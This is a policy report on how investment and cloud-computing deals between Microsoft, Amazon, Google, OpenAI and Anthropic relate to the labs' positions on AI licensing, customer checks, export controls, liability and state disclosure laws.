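# Microsoft, Amazon and Google and the policy positions of OpenAI and Anthropic

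## The companies, their partnerships and the four kinds of rule

OpenAI and Anthropic are American frontier labs ("the labs" for short), meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, and they sell access to those models. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it makes the Claude models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, which run cloud data centres at the largest scale and rent out the computers inside. Their cloud services are Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Since 2019 the hyperscalers have invested tens of billions of dollars in the labs, and the labs have promised to spend several times as much on the hyperscalers' cloud services.

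All five companies also try to influence how governments regulate AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing power to many other customers, so their interests in regulation may differ from a lab's. When a lab takes the same position as a company that supplies its computers and owns some of its shares, outsiders therefore have reason to ask whether the lab would have taken that position without the company's money.

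### Why a lab needs a hyperscaler

Training a frontier model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers or more, called parameters, using a huge body of data. This takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model for customers, called inference, also requires chips, and the cost grows with use.

A lab can buy some of these chips from Nvidia, their largest designer, but it then needs buildings, power and staff to run them. The hyperscalers already have these, and they also design their own AI chips (Trainium at Amazon, the TPU at Google and Maia at Microsoft). In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered all five companies to hand over information about their partnerships. When FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*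 (2025), customers could rent the hyperscalers' own chips but not buy them. That restriction has since loosened a little. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traced a financing vehicle that used about $35 billion of debt to buy Google chips, which it leases to Anthropic.

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, as Zinner reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). In the first half of 2026, these costs fell to 55 percent of revenue, but revenue had reached $16.3 billion, so the company still spent roughly $9 billion. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading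 debut after record IPO* (2026), which would cover about a seventh of the planned spending.

When a hyperscaler invests in an AI lab, much of the money comes back as cloud sales, which gives it a reason to invest that an ordinary investor lacks. FTC staff found that the agreements obliged the labs to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud, and called this circular spending. The hyperscalers also sell the labs' products through their cloud marketplaces. Such marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

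Leaving a partnership is hard even where the contract allows it. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that once engineers have tuned a family of models to one kind of chip, moving the models to another takes a lot of work and may reduce performance.

In this report, "partner" means a hyperscaler that supplies a lab with both computing power and capital, and "supplier" means a company that only rents out servers.

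### How the pairs formed, loosened and crossed

Microsoft was the first of the three to form a partnership, investing in OpenAI in 2019. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) ranks that partnership among the most consequential in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was also OpenAI's only cloud provider until early 2025.

Anthropic never had a single supplier in that sense. The education company DeepLearning.AI recounts in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* that Anthropic used Google Cloud before Amazon invested. Anthropic later named Amazon its primary cloud provider and then its primary training partner, but kept using Google's chips. BCLP calls the result "managed dependence".

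OpenAI's exclusive tie to Microsoft ended in stages. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and revised the Microsoft contract to gain more freedom in where it bought computing power. Less than a week later, it used that freedom to make a large purchase from AWS, which Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) describes.

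Amazon was then only a supplier to OpenAI. It became a partner in early 2026, when it announced a much larger cloud agreement and bought OpenAI shares. Amazon's quarterly report and Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) both record the purchase. Amazon is to invest more under conditions related to specified milestones and a public listing of OpenAI's shares. That commitment lapses if Amazon has not invested the sum by the end of 2028, according to the regulatory filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces.

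On 27 April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusivity with OpenAI. Under the published terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, though they still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents as given in exchange for the change. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage but subject to a total cap. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so part of the new agreement formalised existing practice.

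In November 2025 Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, announced an investment in Anthropic alongside Nvidia, and Claude went on sale on Azure. When Anthropic announced its next funding round, it advertised Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

Anthropic's older partners, Google and Amazon, enlarged their deals in the spring of 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced new TPU capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom, to come online from 2027, and Amazon told its shareholders of a similar expansion with Trainium. Google and Amazon also bought more Anthropic shares. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports Amazon's purchase. Anthropic owes its three cloud partners minimum payments over the coming decade. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the latest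 totals, taken from the amended Form S-1, the registration statement Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public.

| Date | Companies | Capital | Computing power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft and OpenAI | $1 billion | Azure, exclusive until early 2025 | Ars Technica; Fortune |
| 2019 to October 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion in all, including the first $1 billion | Azure | FTC |
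| Early 2023 | Google and Anthropic | $550 million | Google Cloud | FTC |
| October 2023 | Google and Anthropic | Up to $2 billion more | Google Cloud | FTC |
| 2023 to March 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | $4 billion | AWS as primary cloud provider | FTC |
| November 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | $4 billion more | AWS as primary training partner | FTC |
| 3 November 2025 | Amazon and OpenAI | None | At least $38 billion of purchases over seven years | Axios |
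| November 2025 | Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Claude on sale on Azure | *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* |
| February 2026 | Amazon and OpenAI | $15.0 billion in the first quarter; $35 billion more on conditions | $100 billion more over eight years, with about 2 gigawatts of Trainium | Calcbench; *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*; Amazon |
| March and April 2026 | Google and Anthropic | About $10.0 billion; up to $20 billion more on conditions | Several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 | Zinner; Anthropic |
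| April to June 2026 | Amazon and Anthropic | $10 billion; up to $15 billion more on conditions | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium | Newsquawk; Zinner; Amazon |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and its three partners | None | Minimum payments: Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion, Microsoft $44.9 billion | Sean |

Some of the figures are better sourced than others. Microsoft's filing confirms $13 billion of the $13.75 billion. FTC staff relied on the *Wall Street Journal* for the remaining $750 million and for both of Google's 2023 investments. For Amazon's spring purchase, Zinner, working from the S-1, counts about $5.0 billion of shares under an agreement that Amazon signed in April, while Amazon's quarterly report has $10 billion for the three months to June. Both can be right if Amazon bought shares outside that agreement. Adding the earlier $8 billion to the larger figure gives the $18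 billion total that EconoTimes took from Amazon's filing. A total for the whole table would be misleading, because some entries are sums already paid and others are maximums that the companies may never reach.

The purchases are much larger than the investments. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon about six times what Amazon has invested so far. The payments run to April 2036 and are due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A partner therefore has at least as much interest in selling to a lab, which is a very large customer, as in owning shares in it.

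Amazon booked a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Google held roughly 14 percent of Anthropic when investors valued the company at $965 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $135 billion. But these holdings carry little formal power on their own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that has no votes except where the law requires them and is held mainly by "strategic business partners". Any other rights the partners have come from contracts.

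The partnerships now overlap, which makes a neat comparison harder. By the definition above, Microsoft and Amazon are partners of both labs, and Google is a partner of Anthropic and a supplier to OpenAI. Comparing OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, still makes sense because those relationships are the oldest and cover most of the period from 2023. But for 2026, a match between the policy positions of Anthropic and Microsoft, or of OpenAI and Amazon, deserves the same scrutiny.

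All three hyperscalers also compete with the labs they finance. Google builds the Gemini models, Amazon builds the Nova models and Microsoft builds the MAI models. Rules on model developers therefore also apply to the hyperscalers, so a hyperscaler may oppose or support such a rule purely out of self-interest.

### Four kinds of rule

Licensing means that a developer needs government permission to train or release certain models, just as a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine. Pre-release review is milder: a government tests a model before release, by agreement or by compulsion, without a standing licence system.

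A cloud know-your-customer rule requires cloud providers to verify who rents their computing power and to report some customers or uses to the authorities. Banks do much the same when they ask for a passport before opening an account and report suspicious transfers.

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. For example, a shop needs a licence to post military-grade night-vision goggles to a customer abroad. In AI, the listed goods are mostly advanced chips. Remote access is a difficult case because a foreign customer rents the chips over a network and no chip crosses a border.

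Liability rules determine who pays for harm. If a faulty toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner can sue the manufacturer. With AI, the dispute is often about exceptions. A liability shield protects a company from some lawsuits, usually if it meets stated conditions. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can nullify a stricter state rule entirely.

### Did the positions converge, and by what route?

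Convergence here means that a lab's position and its partner's position on the same question moved closer together over time. Two companies that agreed from the start have not converged. The partnership can count as the cause of convergence only if there was a channel, a route by which one company could affect the other's position. A contract right or a shared trade association could be a channel, but its existence doesn't show that either company used it. Influence could run from lab to hyperscaler as easily as the other way.

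The rival explanation is that the companies have grown more alike. The hyperscalers build models, and Anthropic, according to Forlini, now plans its own data centres. Companies in the same business tend to want the same rules, and they can reach the same positions without pressure from each other.

The dates in the table make it harder to tell these explanations apart. The debate over licensing frontier models intensified in 2023, when Microsoft had already been an investor in OpenAI for about four years, so there is hardly any record of OpenAI's positions on these questions before Microsoft invested. Anthropic's record is only slightly more helpful, because Google first invested early that year and Amazon followed within months.

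## What each rule would cost or give a cloud provider and a model developer

The labs have almost no policy record from before the investments, so the comparison needs another baseline. One option is to work out what each company would want if it cared only about profit, and check its stated positions against that. For each rule, this means asking who would have to comply, what compliance would cost, whether competitors would pay more, and how the rule would affect customers and the supply of chips.

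### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require such losses. It can also be profitable even if every rival stays in business, because firms with higher costs produce less, and the large firm can then charge more or sell more. A mandatory product standard, for example, may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

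Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that accept the market price. A cost-raising strategy pays if it pushes up the price by more than it pushes up the dominant firm's own average cost. That happens when

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the small firms to make one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is σ, while ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. With invented values of σ = 1/2, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, the right-hand side is one half, so a rule that adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by about $5. The dominant firm gains if its average cost rises by less than that. If customers would leave at the slightest price increase, ε is very large and the strategy fails.

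This model covers costs that grow with output, as did most of the early work on the subject, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. Much of the cost of complying with AI rules is fixed, since a developer needs lawyers and testers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20 percent for one earning $100 million. The smaller company may have to close, and its customers would then go elsewhere.

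*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) presents a model in which large firms lobby for stricter rules when the rules mainly raise fixed costs, and no firm lobbies for rules that raise only the cost per unit. Macedoni and Weinberger also trained a classifier to sort American companies' lobbying reports by whether they supported or opposed stricter regulation. In more than 20,000 reports, a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th. Among companies of the same size, those with large physical investments, heavy debts and assets that were hard to put to another use tended to oppose regulation.

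On that last point, the hyperscalers should be more hostile to regulation than the labs, because they own the buildings and servers that the labs mostly rent. But the difference is smaller than ownership suggests, because a hyperscaler can rent an idle server to someone else, while Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud partners bind it much as a debt would.

Large firms may not keep the advantage for long. According to *Privacy and Market Concentration*, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent within a week after the EU began to enforce its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2018, and concentration among those vendors rose by 17 percent. The overall change had faded by the end of that year, but it lasted among the advertising vendors that regulators watched most closely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review that draws on several GDPR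 studies, states more firmly that the costs fell on small firms and the benefits went to large ones.

### Licensing

Under licensing, the developer would have to get the licence. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would need licences for their own models too, but OpenAI and Anthropic have less other business to rely on if a regulator delays a release.

Most of the cost would be fixed, and a lab that already tests its models before release would have little to change. Kennard made the same argument about climate policy in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), writing that it shifts market share towards the firms that can adapt most cheaply. In an interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because competitors would have to match them while the large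 companies would not have to spend more.

Whether small rivals pay more depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites SB 1047, a vetoed state bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. A start-up below such a threshold pays nothing while the labs bear the full cost, which gives the start-up a cost advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a regime close to licensing, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. Its threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few developers, and compliance would be a small part of their development spending.

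Wei and colleagues interviewed an economist who doubted that companies could be using regulation as a barrier to entry when a training run costs a billion dollars. The price of chips already keeps small firms out. A lab would therefore probably gain only modestly from licensing in commercial terms, unless the rule also applied to smaller developers or to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

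Those are the developers a hyperscaler least wants to lose. A start-up that competes with OpenAI may rent its servers from Microsoft, so if licensing costs drive it out of business, OpenAI has one less rival but Microsoft loses a customer. Some of the start-up's users would move to OpenAI, and part of their spending would return to Microsoft, but Microsoft would then depend more on a single large customer.

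All three hyperscalers also sell access to other firms' models, including open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator might be slow to license one. That would remove a cheap competitor to the labs' models and leave the hyperscalers with fewer models to sell. A hyperscaler therefore has a commercial reason to resist broad licensing and accept a version that covers only a handful of developers. Pre-release review with no power to block a model would be less of a burden on both the hyperscalers and the labs, and they could more easily agree on it.

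### Customer checks

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would put the work on the cloud provider (Federal Register, 2024). American companies that rent out computing power on which customers run their own software would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

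The Department estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure covers a core group of companies. The high figure also includes the industries that resell cloud services, where the Department did not know how many firms the rule would apply to. It expected each identity check to take an employee 20 minutes, and each firm to spend an average of 274 hours, or about seven working weeks, learning the rule and setting up a programme.

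Complying with the rule is trivial for Amazon but a burden for a small reseller. The Department rejected an exemption for small firms because attackers could have used them instead. The hyperscalers might therefore gain a small advantage over smaller American clouds. They should worry more about losing foreign customers who dislike being reported to the US government and can rent from a foreign cloud that the rule does not cover.

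A lab would get most of the benefit with almost no burden. It would face no identity check because it is an American customer. Selling access to a finished model also seems to fall outside the proposed definition, since the buyer cannot run software it chooses on the lab's machines. Foreign competitors would find it harder to train large models on American clouds unnoticed.

The lab's interest changes if the duty extends to computers that a company owns and uses itself. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) raised that possibility for any company with enough computing power. The extended duty would cover the hyperscalers' own training runs immediately, and Anthropic's once its planned data centres open.

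### Export controls

Export controls apply to whoever ships the chips, including a cloud provider equipping a data centre abroad. The labs rarely ship chips, but the rules can still apply to them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined worldwide chip licensing with controls on the parameters of closed models, which their developers keep private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). To serve foreign customers from a data centre near them, a lab has to send those parameters there.

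For a lab, the main attraction is that Chinese developers get fewer chips. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China also remain available to American buyers. According to Baker McKenzie, the January 2026 rule allowing case-by-case approval of some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, required certification that US supply was sufficient. Labs have good reason to care about that condition because computing power is their largest expense.

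A large cloud provider has more to lose. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres linked to work as one count together towards that limit. A cloud provider therefore loses some Chinese customers or has to serve them on machines kept separate from the rest.

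The same rule also helps the hyperscalers by raising foreign rivals' costs. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying recipients with American headquarters, subject to reporting. A Malaysian cloud company may need a licence where Amazon does not. The hyperscalers' commercial interest therefore depends on a control's design as well as its strictness. They should dislike a worldwide licensing system and favour an exemption for American companies. The labs should favour such an exemption too, because they need somewhere to run their models abroad.

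Export controls can require customer checks. To get a licence under the January 2026 rule (published in the Federal Register), an applicant had to list remote users based in China and seven other places, and the recipient of the chips had to screen its customers.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all design AI chips, but only Google's and Amazon's are in the labs' contracts at gigawatt scale. Nvidia supplies those two companies but also competes with their chips, so a larger American supply of Nvidia chips probably helps Microsoft more than it helps Google or Amazon. A control that covered Google's and Amazon's own chips would also limit where they could install them.

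### Liability

Suppose a hospital uses a scheduling assistant that a software firm built on Claude, which the firm rents through AWS. The assistant cancels an urgent appointment and a patient is harmed. Lawmakers can place liability on Anthropic, which developed the model, or on the software firm and the hospital, which deployed it. Anthropic would prefer the second. One expert told Wei and colleagues that shifting requirements from developers to deployers was one form industry capture of AI policy could take.

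A hyperscaler can have every role in this chain. Amazon should want the developer to pay when AWS resells Claude, but the customer to pay when it sells its own Nova models, because it is then the developer. Microsoft also builds OpenAI's models into its own products, which makes it more like the software firm. Each partner also loses as a shareholder if a lab it has invested in has to pay large damages.

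Liability also affects small rivals differently than a licensing fee does. A start-up with $10 million cannot pay $1 billion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit weighs more heavily on a company that can. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the major AI developers are too poor to cover damages. It also considers developers unlikely to be held liable, without significant changes to the law, for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because the cause would be so hard to trace. A liability shield that depends on meeting safety conditions replaces this uncertain risk with a mostly fixed cost, which suits large companies.

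Federal preemption should attract both cloud providers and model developers, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones. They would give up a small advantage over companies with few lawyers, which have the most trouble complying with differing state laws.

### Belief and reputation

Companies may also support a rule because the people who run them think it is right. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews with experts from government, academia and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of them feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of those thought it was not yet a goal because developers had little commercial success to protect, which is no longer true. One expert believed that some companies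 truly put public safety first when they support rules, while another expected other companies to exploit that support for their own ends.

*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023), a paper on climate policy, distinguishes two kinds of corporate support, which can help sort these cases. Support is "sincere" when a policy fits a company's economic interests, whatever its executives believe. It is "strategic" when a company backs a rule it would rather not have because it fears a stricter one, a public campaign or being the last to object. Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to turn back into opposition quickly once political conditions change.

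Reputation is harder to classify, because a lab that sells to banks and hospitals can earn money from looking careful. A position that costs the lab money but protects its image may therefore still be commercial. Macedoni and Weinberger used companies' environmental and social ratings to test whether reputation explained the link between size and support for regulation, and the link stayed the same. But a 12-point difference across thousands of reports is weak evidence of why any one company took a position.

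The best evidence that a lab's positions aren't purely commercial would be its support for a rule that costs it more than it costs its competitors, such as licensing with a high threshold. The evidence would be stronger if the lab also lobbied for the rule in private, since Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive in private than in public. It would be stronger still if the lab kept supporting the rule after it lost political support and other companies stopped backing it. A position that serves a lab's commercial interest can still be sincere, because someone can believe that export controls prevent a catastrophe and also profit from them.

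The predictions below deliberately leave out belief and reputation.

| Rule | Labs | Partners | Where interests coincide or clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Mild support if it covers smaller and open-weight developers; little reason for support if it exempts them | Oppose broad licensing; accept a narrow version | Clash over smaller and open-weight developers; coincide on light pre-release review |
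| Customer checks | Support, unless the duty covers computers they own | Accept cheap identity checks; oppose reporting that drives foreign customers away | Clash, because the partners do the work and the labs gain |
| Export controls | Support limits on Chinese developers' access to chips; oppose limits on running their own models abroad | Oppose limits on where they can build and whom they can serve; Google and Amazon also protect their own chips | Clash over Chinese cloud customers; coincide on exemptions for American companies |
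| Liability and preemption | Favour liability for deployers, shields and preemption | Favour shields and preemption; otherwise depends on whether they develop, resell or deploy the model | Coincide on shields and preemption; clash over who pays when a partner resells or deploys a lab's model |

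## Licensing, pre-release review and disclosure duties

Within nine days of each other in May 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both asked the US government to require licences for AI. Microsoft proposed more licensing requirements than OpenAI did, although commercial interest should make a cloud provider warier of licensing than a lab.

### Licences for models and for data centres

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new AI licensing agency in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. The agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. It would also set safety standards, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman wanted regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and wanted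 small companies and open-source projects left alone.

The proposal exempted smaller competitors, so it ran against OpenAI's commercial interest. But making it carried little risk, because Congress had no licensing bill before it. OpenAI had been less welcoming of regulation in private. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to class its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a label that brings testing and record-keeping duties. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large providers.

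Microsoft published its own proposal, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, on 25 May 2023. The proposal divided the industry into three layers: the applications people use, the models beneath them, and the data centres where the models run. Microsoft thought existing law could handle most problems with applications. It wanted new rules for the other two layers, preferably administered by a new agency.

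The model licence would have applied only to "highly capable" models, which the government would have to define. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and outside experts test it before release. The risks found in testing would determine how widely the developer could deploy the model, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The second licence was for data centre operators, who would have to show adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems, and carry out some customer checks. Licensed models were supposed to run in licensed data centres.

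This second licence helps to explain why a hyperscaler would ask to be regulated. Microsoft already had to meet demanding security standards to sell cloud services to governments and banks, while a small cloud company would have had to build much of that from scratch. The proposal would also have made highly capable open-weight models hard to release, since a developer cannot keep a model inside licensed data centres once anyone can download it. Microsoft sold access to such models too, but in May 2023 its main AI product was OpenAI's technology. These commercial interests do not show that Microsoft was insincere, and its president, Brad Smith, argued for licensing again before the same Senate subcommittee in September.

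Anthropic and Google responded that June to a Commerce Department agency's request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic wanted developers to report large training runs to the government in confidence and to disclose their evaluation methods and results. It also wanted more public money for the science of testing, but it did not call for licensing. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred existing regulators, such as those for health and finance, to oversee AI in their own fields with technical help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

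Amazon is not known to have taken a public position on licensing in 2023, but in July it joined the other four companies in making voluntary commitments at the White House. These included internal and external testing of models before release and publishing the models' capabilities and limits. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of this compulsory. Developers had to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. These requirements were much closer to Anthropic's request than to OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

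OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on licensing from the start, so their positions had little room to converge. Anthropic and Google started further apart, though neither wanted licences.

### The retreat from licensing

On 1 November 2024 Microsoft published a joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and had campaigned against state regulation of AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Smith signed it with the firm's two founders. They argued that governments should regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, aim the rules at people who misuse AI, and avoid new barriers for start-ups. They also defended open-source AI and did not mention licences.

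A company can hold both positions if the licences cover very few developers. But in eighteen months the emphasis had changed completely, from what the most capable developers should have to prove to exemptions for small ones. Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation* says Microsoft has never deviated from its 2023 blueprint. Microsoft has not publicly withdrawn the blueprint, but it has changed its position in practice, because it stopped asking for licensing for two years.

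The statement came out four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election, so the change of government cannot have caused it, although Microsoft may have been preparing for one. OpenAI had also begun to shift its position before the election. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was later vetoed, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. After the bill was amended, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

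Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and then asked for ideas for an "AI Action Plan". *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the submissions that March. OpenAI no longer wanted federal legislation and proposed a narrow, voluntary framework that would override state laws. Companies that joined would let the government test new capabilities in return for government contracts and warnings of security threats. Meyer points out that OpenAI and most other leading developers had already promised such testing under Biden. OpenAI was therefore offering a small concession in exchange for substantial benefits.

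Google was willing to accept federal rules as long as they dealt with particular uses of AI and didn't hold developers responsible for misuse. It also wanted an international norm under which only a company's home government could evaluate its models in depth. This position resembled the one Google held in 2023. Anthropic asked for NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, both of which had just suffered mass firings, to have a strong role in security evaluation. Microsoft had published only a blog post by Smith about export controls at that point, and no position on federal oversight was found for Amazon.

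Altman's reversal became explicit on 8 May 2025, when he told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two years earlier, he had recommended an agency with that power. Smith testified at the same hearing, mostly about infrastructure, skilled workers and exports, and did not renew Microsoft's call for licences. Fast Company Middle East dates similar testimony by Altman to June 2026, but the date may be a mistake because the description closely matches the 2025 hearing.

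The shifts by OpenAI and Microsoft both fit Vormedal and Meckling's idea of strategic support, since licensing looked possible in 2023 and had no realistic chance of passing by 2025. Altman and Smith might also have changed their minds as competition from China came to seem more urgent to many people in the industry. The order of events gives no clear sign that one company led the other. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before Microsoft issued its statement with a16z, which in turn came before OpenAI's March submission.

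### The disclosure laws in California and New York

With no federal law in sight, two states passed laws that dropped permission and required publication instead.

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who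 raise safety concerns and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 gives nobody in California the power to stop a release. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied. The fines are also small for companies that earn billions, so the law relies heavily on embarrassment and on what outsiders do with the information developers publish.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its original text prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York added a 72-hour deadline for incident reports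 and an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it, though it said it still preferred a federal standard. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it urged the governor to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. After the governor signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards harmony with federal rules. The labs were closer on the RAISE Act. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had worried in June that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, but when Hochul signed the milder version, both labs expressed support and asked Congress to act.

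We found no individual position on either law from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. This doesn't show that they were neutral, since a company can leave its opposition to a trade association. All three, like both labs, signed the EU code, whose safety chapter commits signatories to much the same risk frameworks and incident reports as SB 53. They were therefore willing to accept such duties in Europe, where the AI Act made the duties hard to avoid.

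Commercial interest, as well as sincere belief, could explain Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so the law mainly required competitors to do the same. Its lobbying of Congress in 2025 is harder to explain by commercial interest. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against federal preemption of state AI laws, and irritating the White House by doing so.

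OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again over a Massachusetts safety bill in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic backed a version requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the findings, and civil penalties that the state attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. By then Anthropic's official position was that "transparency alone is insufficient", as quoted by Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic's Massachusetts endorsement is better evidence of conviction than its endorsement of SB 53, because a company that already discloses a lot gains little from rules that go beyond disclosure.

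### Voluntary review in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The order explicitly avoided a licensing system, according to *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026). Within weeks, officials pressed OpenAI to hold back the public launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI at first gave access only to partners the government had vetted, and later set the public launch for 9 July.

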